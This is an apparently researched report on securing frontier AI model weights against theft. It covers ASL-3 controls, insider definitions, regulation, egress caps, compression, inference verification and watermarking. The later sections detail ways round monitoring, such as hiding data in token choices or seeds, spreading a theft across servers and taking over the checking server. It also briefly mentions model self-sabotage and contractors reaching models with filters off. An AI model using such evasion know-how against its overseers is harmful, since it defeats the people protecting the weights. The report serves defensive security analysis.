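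AI Safety Levels (ASLs) come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy from 2023, and differ from RAND's similarly named levels. Each level was a set of safeguards that Anthropic would introduce once its models reached a certain capability. The main trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

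One half of ASL-3 makes it harder to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through the API. The other half protects the weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's filters. Anthropic mainly wanted to keep the model away from people who could not build such weapons on their own. It did not design ASL-3 to stop a rival state from saving itself years of research by stealing the weights.

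### More than a hundred controls

Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls. Before choosing them, it identified six ways an attacker could make progress. Four lead into the company, through employees' devices, suppliers, offices and cloud servers. The other two are turning limited access into wider access and moving the data out.

| Function | Main controls | Known limits in May 2025 |
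|---|---|---|
| Preventing entry | Company laptops run only approved programs. Staff log in with physical keys. Anthropic scans outside software and buys hardware from vetted sellers. | Anthropic credits the rule on approved programs only with blocking "less sophisticated malware" |
| Containing an intruder | Anthropic divides its network into segments, gives each role only the permissions it needs and requires extra review for some code changes | Some exceptions and bypasses remained |
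| Controlling access to weights | An employee needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. | Two colluding employees could approve each other |
| Detecting theft | Central logs, automatic alerts, decoys and a cap on outgoing data | The cap was preliminary |

Because permissions expire, each new period of access requires a request and a reason, which leaves the monitoring team with fewer events to check. In 2024 Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert about an employee's unusual working hours.

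The physical key could also stop a forged login like the one Storm-0558 used, if the system guarding the weights checks the key directly. If that system relies on a shared login service to check it, a forged identity might still be accepted. Anthropic's description doesn't specify which of these arrangements it uses.

Code reviews take a lot of staff time, so Anthropic has Claude help with routine ones, especially for less sensitive files. This gives staff more time to review important changes, but it also gives the model a small role in protecting its own weights.

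When the programme started, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". That was near the bottom of the 5 to 10% the company had expected to need, even counting the adjacent roles, and slightly above the 5% that RAND suggests for SL3.

The number of controls is a poor measure of their strength. Google had many, and they did not stop Linwei Ding. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, and a single exception on a server that holds the weights could matter more than dozens of controls elsewhere.

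### Which attackers the programme covers

Anthropic's stated aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy specifies which attackers it means.

| Attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without state backing | Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days |
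| States | Programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" | "State-sponsored programs that specifically target us" |
| Insiders | Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

ASL-3 therefore covers a state attack only if the state is not targeting Anthropic in particular. It covers an intelligence service that sends the same deceptive email to thousands of companies, but not one that writes an email for a specific Anthropic engineer. Anthropic also explicitly excludes advanced persistent threats (APTs), so it does not promise that ASL-3 will stop the attackers who have the most to gain from a frontier model.

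Anthropic justifies leaving such groups out by arguing that the model should not meaningfully increase the harm they can do. This is reasonable for the weapons ASL-3 addresses, since a state with its own weapons laboratories needs less help from a model than a few students do. But the argument doesn't apply to a state that wants the model for economic or military reasons.

It has also become weaker as models have improved at hacking. A state with a copy of Claude Mythos Preview could use it to find flaws and write exploits without Anthropic watching, which would increase the state's ability to do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for stronger security. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking was still not one of the policy's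 four main threats more than a year later.

### The change to the insider definition

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 launched. Until then the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described this as a minor revision.

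In this footnote "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. An employee who can request an hour's access to a system that processes the weights counts as a sophisticated insider even if they can't hack, while a skilled hacker in the sales department who cannot request it counts as a "basic" one. Ding would probably have been out of scope if he had run Claude's servers instead of writing software for Google's data centres.

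The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records why the company left some attackers out of ASL-3 security. The danger from weapons grows with the number of people who can use an unfiltered model, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the filters) was more likely than a theft to give many people that access. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that they added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but with those models Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

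The argument works better for a thief who quietly sells the weights to a single buyer than for one who publishes them. If Claude's weights were published, copies would probably spread as LLaMA's did and give large numbers of people the unfiltered access Anthropic wanted to prevent. A single employee with access could publish them, however few employees have it.

Excluding these employees also complicates the defence against attackers who remain in scope. A criminal group often gets in by taking over an employee's account, and the most useful accounts belong to people who can reach the weights. To stop the group, Anthropic has to limit what such an account can do, no matter who is using it. The two-person rule does this to some extent, so the company may in practice be better protected against its own staff than it promises to be.

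The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have noticed, as it prepared to activate the programme, that the old standard in the footnote was stricter than the threat required. Or it may have found that it could not meet that standard in time. The published documents do not show which is right.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Claude also runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop their own AI models. In November 2025 a critic argued in an online discussion that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy, because Anthropic promises to stop corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and the critic thought a competent team could then read the weights from them.

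The critic argued that a policy that promises protection against corporate spies should either cover these three companies or openly exclude them. The critic did not call Anthropic's use of their data centres reckless, and put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at around 6%.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections wherever its models run, including in partners' clouds, and had made no exceptions. The officer declined to discuss individual partners.

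Another Anthropic employee first said the scenario was out of scope because of the May change. Later in the discussion, the employee counted partners' staff as in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The employee believed Anthropic was highly protected against these staff, but did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted the partners.

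These answers differ because the footnote is ambiguous. It defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who repairs servers. The employee had understood the definition to mean people authorised to use the weights themselves, and did not know why the footnote was worded differently. The critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access.

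Another participant objected that standing next to a server does not let someone read its data. Amazon designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot log in to customers' machines, and a security firm that examined the design found no gaps. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections, and that Anthropic itself had called for safeguards that data centres did not normally have.

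Anthropic could clarify its wording by stating in one sentence whether partners' staff count as insiders and roughly how many people this covers. Showing whether the weights are safe from those people is harder because it requires a test. An outside team could try to extract the weights from a server running Claude, using the physical access and administrator rights of a partner's own staff, and publish the result. It would also help to know whether a partner can start a new server with readable weights without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, such as penetration tests and protection against insiders, but this requirement is weaker evidence of security than a test result would be.

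### State attackers in the 2026 policy

Anthropic once committed, in version 2.2, to at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. It described ASL-4 as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" but never defined it in detail.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against states is now in the second group. As of July, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model:

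- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons
- models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up

Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for its own models. It also plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for signs of theft or sabotage, and pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that work on two such projects had begun by April 2026.

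Anthropic gives two reasons for the split. First, if it stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Second, some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cites RAND's view that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. But Anthropic recommends SL4, so RAND's view of SL5 does little to explain why the company could not commit to SL4 on its own.

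*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but did not lower any existing protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself.

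Two conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such a case, it will match them or wait until it can. Neither commitment applies in a close race where some developers have weak security, which is also when a state would have several frontier models to choose from.

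Google DeepMind had already attached a similar condition in February 2025. Its framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models with dangerous hacking or weapons capabilities and SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but the company warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lists security practices for its more capable models, such as access management and defence in depth, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level. Google DeepMind's framework is therefore clearer about which attacker a model should withstand.

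### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. According to rud.is, more of the changes in the August 2026 edition concern hacking capabilities than any other subject, and some of these are in the appendix on weight security. Anthropic also disclosed in that edition that a classifier (a model that blocks dangerous requests) had been missing from some traffic for eleven months without the company noticing.

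The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get an API key, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The contractors got into a system that answers requests, which Anthropic guards less closely than the weights. Still, the slow detection matters more than the fast response when protecting weights, because a thief needs to copy the file only once.

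Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing both failures. The failures also show why a list of controls is not enough. One filter was off for almost a year while everyone believed it was running, and the same could happen to an alarm on the weights.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read Anthropic's policy and compare versions, which is how the change to the footnote came to light. The company also holds standard security certificates, such as ISO 27001, for which auditors check that it has suitable procedures and follows them, but do not try to steal the weights. Anthropic hires outside experts to attack its systems, though its account of ASL-3 includes no success rates.

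The current policy adds two outside checks, but neither has to judge how secure the weights are. A yearly review examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic must also arrange a review of all or part of a report, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed part of the February 2026 report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR was evidently willing to criticise Anthropic, but the section it reviewed was not about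 security.

Anthropic has good reason to keep some details of its defences secret, because a full description would help attackers. An independent reviewer who sees everything and publishes only a conclusion would avoid this problem, and the policy already allows for such reviewers.

### A duty to describe and a duty to reach a level

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. It prescribes no level of security. A developer can comply whether it promises to stop organised criminals or promises less, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to narrow the promise. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on a framework that the developer writes and publishes.

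Under the California law, a theft of weights may even go unreported. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. A government that secretly runs a stolen model would rarely cause an injury that anyone could trace to the theft. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested counting any unauthorised removal of weights, whether or not it leads to harm.

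European law comes closer to requiring a level of security. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they set a security goal and take measures to meet it. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). Anthropic's exclusion of employees with access to the weights might be hard to defend under these rules, but words like "adequate" leave a lot of room for argument.

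Audits would add an outside check, but an audit law such as the one in Illinois can only be as demanding as the standard the auditors apply. Auditors who compare a developer's conduct with its own framework can confirm that it did what it promised. If the framework excludes state-level attackers, even a perfect audit will not cover defences against them.

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked for better approaches in other industries. It examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design four options for AI.

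| Option | How outsiders would check | Expected security |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Inspections, audits and government attack tests | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors and regular scans | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Outside assessors and a review committee | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No compulsory check | Low |

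Only the government-enforced standards would explicitly aim to protect against states. Mitch and colleagues also expect them to cost the industry the most. Voluntary schemes have to keep their requirements light enough for companies to join. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on case studies and interviews, and do not compare how often companies under each system lost data. But the argument about voluntary schemes matches what happened at Anthropic, which changed its policy's requirement to protect against states into a recommendation once it concluded that its competitors might not follow.

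Even an inspector with full access would need many tests to support a strong claim about security. If a red team makes ten independent attempts to steal the weights and all of them fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 26% per attempt (at 95% confidence). To rule out a chance above 5%, the team would have to fail 59 times in a row. The result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers, so a government that wants evidence about protection against states would probably have to lend testers from its own intelligence services.

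## Limits on outgoing data: how far the size of the weights helps the defender

Anthropic's ASL-3 programme includes an egress limit, a cap on the data leaving the machines that hold the weights, which is meant to work even after an attacker has got in. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a text answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a developer can set the cap high enough to let answers through but low enough to make copying the whole file very slow.

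Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish copying out the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising many of its other systems. The announcement gives no figure for the cap.

Most defences against theft depend on identifying who is requesting the weights, so they fail against a forged login or a dishonest employee. A cap on outgoing data applies to everyone, regardless of identity. Two terabytes of weights could be copied out within hours over an unrestricted connection, but would take 2,000 days under a cap of one gigabyte a day.

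### What the cap has to cover

A cap works only if it covers every connection out of the protected area. The machines send out logs, crash reports and backups as well as answers to customers, and engineers copy files to their own computers. The developer must also send whole weight files whenever it delivers a new model to another data centre or a partner. If that connection is exempt from the cap, an attacker needs only a few hours to steal the weights through it.

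*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways around a cap. An employee with valid credentials could copy the weights from a development machine to outside cloud storage. A thief could also take an encrypted backup from a less protected system, and would then need only the decryption key from the main one. The key is typically 32 bytes long, so no practical cap would stop it from being sent out.

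A cap also can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, or protect a second copy of the weights on a machine outside the boundary. Guards and searches have to stop the disk. To protect the second copy, the developer has to know where all its copies are, which is why RAND recommends keeping them in a few centrally managed places from SL3 onwards.

From SL4 upward, RAND asks for limits enforced by hardware, because an attacker who controls a server could switch off a limit that runs in its software. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could get around per-server limits by taking one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, so the developer also has to limit, or at least monitor, the total data leaving all the servers.

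A popular service sends out a lot of data. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. That is three terabytes a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 terabytes they assume for the weights of a model like GPT-4. An attacker who could use all of this traffic could extract the weights in 29 hours without exceeding the normal volume. So a cap sized to real traffic protects the weights only if the attacker can use just a small part of it.

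### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues calculate how long a theft would take under these conditions. Their attacker has taken over a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so everything that leaves has to look like an ordinary answer. The attacker therefore opens fake customer accounts and receives the weights piece by piece, hidden in the answers. The theft takes T days:

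T = M·c / (E·N·s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression. It is 1 without compression and 1/16 if the thief makes the file 16 times smaller.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to one user in a day.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

M·c is the amount that has to leave, and E·N·s is the amount that can leave unseen in a day. If the developer has a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief finishes with a probability of

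(1-p)^T

The table gives the thief's chances if the weights total two terabytes and one gigabyte a day leaves unseen. It uses two values of p, the daily chance of discovery. The first, 1%, is an illustration. The second, about 0.6%, would produce the median of 122 days that Mandiant reported for discovering espionage.

| Compression | Data to move | Days | Success if p is 1% | Success if p is 0.6% |
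|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 2,000 | Two in a billion | One in 86,000 |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 125 | 28% | 49% |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 | 82% | 89% |

Without compression, the size of the weights protects them almost completely. With 100-fold compression it hardly helps at all.

A developer can also use the formula to work out the cap it needs. If p is 1%, the theft has to take at least 459 days to keep the thief's chance of success below 1%. The hidden flow would then have to stay below about 4.4 gigabytes a day for an uncompressed file, 270 megabytes a day at 16-fold compression and 44 megabytes a day at 100-fold.

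The formula for the theft's chance of success assumes that p is the same every day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to notice. A worse problem for the defender is that the monitoring may be unable to detect the attacker's method, in which case it fails every day. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring cannot detect the method and a 50% chance that it catches the thief with a probability of 2% a day. The average daily chance of detection is still 1%, but a 125-day theft now succeeds 54% of the time instead of 28%.

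Slowing down a theft has some value even if nobody detects it. A thief who needs 2,000 days to copy the weights ends up with a model more than five years old, and a newer open model, free to download, would probably be more useful by then.

### Text is easier to cap than video

The result depends heavily on what the model produces. For their example of a model like GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker could run up to 200,000 fake accounts a day (0.2% of all users) and hide data in up to a tenth of the output. With both at their maximum, the formula gives these times:

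| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Time uncompressed | Time at 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are the attacker's best cases, and running 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion would be hard. But the relative differences between the rows don't depend on the number of accounts. One image a day per user makes the theft 51 times faster, a larger speedup than 32-fold compression gives.

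This suggests putting the cap inside the data centre, between the language model and the systems that turn its text into speech or pictures. The server with the most valuable weights then sends out only text, however much video the customer receives. Brown and colleagues recommend this separation, but it isn't possible when a single model produces the images or speech itself.

A developer can also reduce N by checking customers' identities, and E by limiting how much each account can receive. Both would inconvenience some legitimate customers, especially businesses that generate large amounts of text.

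### How much smaller a thief can make the file

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work immediately and run fast. A thief can compress the weights much more by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later through further training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion weights, originally stored at 16 bits each. They compressed each model to different sizes, trained the compressed versions further and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

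| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | MMLU after repair | MMLU of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The best result came from compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The model lost only 1.6 points, and the repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. When a leading method for compressing models that have to run efficiently was used to reach the same size, the model did no better than guessing.

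The exam probably understates the damage. On a test of how well the model predicts ordinary web text, compression raised its error from 3.28 to 3.69. That increase is more than half the gap between the uncompressed model and the larger Qwen2-7B, which has an error of 2.55 before compression.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight and scoring below the uncompressed model with 1.5 billion weights. A thief would have been better off with the smaller model. But the larger one got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the other, so it is unclear whether it was harder to compress or not repaired enough.

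The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression, comes from Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It is based on weight error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully evaluate the compressed Llama models, so the figure does not directly measure what a copy 160 times smaller could do.

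Information theory gives a reason for doubt. If weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, even the best possible compression to R bits each would leave an error equal to this share of their variance:

2^(-2R)

At 1.15 bits the error is 20% of the variance, which further training may be able to repair. At 0.1 bits it is 87%, so very little of the original would survive. Real weights are not independent, so a compression method can exploit the patterns among them, but it would need a great many patterns to make up the difference. Larger models also tend to have smaller individual weights, so an error that looks low in absolute terms may be large relative to the weights.

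### From small models to frontier models

The evidence for models near the frontier is therefore thin and mixed. In the Pythia family of open models, the weight error fell as the models got larger. A state could also pay for far more repair than these experiments used. If repairing a stolen GPT-4 took 5% of the original training effort, it would cost about $3.9 million, based on RAND's figure of $78 million for the training. That is within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation.

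However, a frontier model is worth stealing mainly for what it can do beyond freely available models, and MMLU measures little of this. For example, small losses accumulate over the many steps of a long task. If compression lowered a model's success rate from 99% to 97% per step, its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error would fall from 61% to 22%. Some of these abilities also come from late stages of training, and a thief may not have the right training tasks for them.

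Bits per weight are a more useful measure of compression than a ratio such as "16-fold", which depends on the starting point. A trillion weights compressed to 1.15 bits each take up 144 gigabytes however the developer stores them, even if it already runs the model at four bits per weight and the thief can compress it only three- or fourfold further. In the worked example, stealing them would take 144 days, with a 24% chance of success. At SL5, RAND allows 50 gigabytes a month out of an isolated network, so this amount could leave within three months.

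A developer can find out how far its own model compresses by compressing a copy inside its secure environment, repairing it and measuring what it can still do. It can then set the cap accordingly. Until it has done so, about one bit per weight seems a sensible planning assumption, with 100-fold compression as a stress test.

Making the weights harder to compress has helped little so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to have less regular weights, which made them 3 to 10% harder to compress. In the worked example, a 10% improvement would lengthen a 125-day theft by less than two weeks and lower its chance of success from 28% to 25%. They also tried an older idea, in which the server keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues concluded that this is not enough on its own, because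 an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement.

### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

Reducing s, the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, looks more promising. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose inference verification, which recomputes a random sample of answers on a separate server.

It works because a model's answers are more repeatable than they look. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the server picks one using random-looking numbers, which are all determined by a starting number called the seed. A second server with the same model, question, settings and seed should produce the same answer. To hide data in an answer, an attacker has to send some tokens that the model would not have produced.

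The developer logs every question and answer with its seed. A second server with a trusted copy of the model samples entries from the log and checks each token.

Even when nobody has tampered with a model, it can give different answers to the same question with the same seed, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers split at about 5% of the points, nearly always into two versions. An attacker can hide data at such points by choosing between tokens that both look normal.

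A choice between k acceptable tokens can carry at most

log2(k)

bits. If only one token is acceptable, it carries nothing. With two acceptable tokens it carries one bit, and a free choice from a whole vocabulary carries about 16. So if 2% of the tokens in an answer allow a choice between two, the answer can carry on average 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of the maximum. The limit applies to every way of hiding data in the choice of tokens, including methods that no defender has thought of.

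In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the remaining capacity for smuggling out data was less than 0.5% of the maximum, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Their example leaves out compression. If the attacker compressed the file 16-fold, the theft would take less than two weeks instead of 200 days, and with 100-fold compression it would take two days. But the example also assumes that the attacker receives all the traffic. If the attacker received only 0.2% of it, as Brown and colleagues assume, even the file compressed 100-fold would take 1,000 days.

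The factor of 200 also somewhat overstates the benefit of verification, because it assumes an attacker who could otherwise send any tokens, including gibberish that a simple filter would catch. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who hides about five bits in each word of natural-looking text, which is a little under four bits per token. Verification allows about 0.08 bits per token, so it would slow this attacker down roughly 50-fold. In the worked example, that would lengthen the 20 days at 100-fold compression to more than two and a half years.

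### What verification costs and assumes

Checking answers takes little computing because a server can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once, whereas it has to write them one after another. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of checking at three to five times that of writing for short texts, and higher for long ones. Checking 1% of all answers would therefore add about 0.2 to 0.3% to the computing needed to produce them.

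Sampling even 1% of traffic may be more than necessary. If one answer in 100 carries hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends out a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte answers sends 500 million of them, so the larger sample is 0.0025% of a day's traffic.

False alarms could be a bigger burden than the computing. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as under 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If each token of a 500-token answer had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of honest answers would contain at least one. At 1%, more than 99% would. A developer therefore can't investigate every suspicious token and has to combine the evidence by customer, by server or over time. The best way to combine it depends on how the attacker spreads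 the data, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The researchers leave this question open.

When enough evidence of hidden data accumulates, the developer can slow down the accounts involved, isolate the server, or hold back an answer and generate it again. Holding answers back stops the hidden data from leaving, but customers would have to wait for the check.

The whole scheme rests on several assumptions:

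- The attacker controls neither the second server nor its copy of the model.
- The log contains every message that leaves, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the second server will check.
- The attacker can't choose the seeds, because the choice of seed could itself carry data.
- Nothing leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

An attacker skilled enough to take over the servers that answer customers will also try to take over the server that checks them. If the same administrators manage both, a single stolen account could defeat the scheme. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a separate team should run the checking server in an isolated environment. This is easier than isolating the main servers, because the checking server doesn't need to be fast or connected to customers. It could run simple code that rarely changes and send out little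 more than its results.

The tests used four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights and covered only text. They did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts the text and the large one checks it. Some versions accept more than one possible token at a given point, which would leave more room for hidden data. An attacker could also look for questions whose answers split more often than usual.

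There are signs of practical interest in the scheme. The researchers thank a colleague for insights from using it in practice, though they don't name a developer that runs it. Recomputing answers also reveals ordinary server faults, so a developer may want such a system even if it thinks hidden data is an unlikely threat.

### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues consider forensic watermarking the most attractive of the defences they tested. The developer makes tiny changes to some of the weights in a copy of the model to encode when and where it made that copy. The changes barely affect the model. Adding a mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, so a developer could give every copy its own mark.

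A watermark lets a developer identify a stolen copy of its model, but only if the developer can read the copy's weights, because the model's answers don't reveal the mark. It does not prevent or slow the theft. Watermarks are useful when a thief publishes the weights. In the Mistral leak, a separate mark in each customer's copy would have shown whose copy it was. People who know that their copy is marked may also be less willing to pass it on. A watermark does little to deter a state that runs a stolen model on its own machines, because the developer will never see those weights.

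It is also unclear how well the mark would survive a theft like the one in the compression experiments. Brown and colleagues recovered it without error after 1.2 million tokens of further training, but they used between 50 million and a billion tokens to repair their compressed models. Heavy compression might also blur such small changes. They did not test the mark against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

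### Whether caps are workable

RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and thought a developer could introduce them without much effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm it.

RAND does not report the detailed arguments, but the experts may partly have had different systems in mind. A server that only answers customers in text has fairly predictable traffic, so customers would not notice a limit set slightly above their normal use. If the developer also verifies answers and checks who its customers are, the formula implies that stealing even a heavily compressed model would take years.

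Research traffic is much harder to fit under a cap. Researchers who study a model's internals record the numbers it computes at each step, and these records can be larger than the model itself. They also move data sets and trial versions of models between machines, often in ways nobody planned. A second server can't easily check this traffic because there is no expected content to compare it with. A tight cap would force researchers to do their analysis inside the protected environment and take out only the results. Training one model across several data centres needs even more bandwidth.

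The sceptics are also right that a cap alone is weak. If the developer sets it by total traffic, an attacker could still send out the whole file within a day or two, or within hours if it is compressed. In that case, most of the protection comes from forcing the attacker to hide the transfer, which requires inspection, account checks and someone to respond to alarms.

Anthropic's announcement a year after RAND's report settles part of the dispute, since at least one frontier developer found some form of cap compatible with its work. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits required it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. But its cap was preliminary and may be loose, and the experts expected tight caps to cause the problems.

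A developer could measure how well its own cap works. RAND's list for SL4 includes regular manual and automated attempts to extract the weights. If the testers start with control of a server and record how many gigabytes they extract before someone stops them, the developer can replace its guesses for the daily flow and p with measurements. It would have to repeat the test whenever it adds a new kind of output, since adding images to a text service could shorten a theft from months to days.

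## Encrypting weights in use: confidential computing and the 2025 hardware attacks

Caps on outgoing data slow down a thief who can already read the weights. Encryption can stop the thief from reading them, and it works well while the weights are in storage or being sent to another data centre. But a processor can't calculate with encrypted weights at anywhere near normal speed, so it has to decrypt them first. While a model serves customers, some machine therefore always has a readable copy of its weights in memory.

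Confidential computing, which RAND calls for from SL4 upward, aims to protect the copy of the weights in use by keeping it inside a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the resulting separation of roles, in which a cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data.

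### How the weights reach the chip

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the GPU also needs a host processor with a matching feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. NVIDIA has published only part of the design, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest from patents and from the messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

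Loading a protected model takes roughly six steps:

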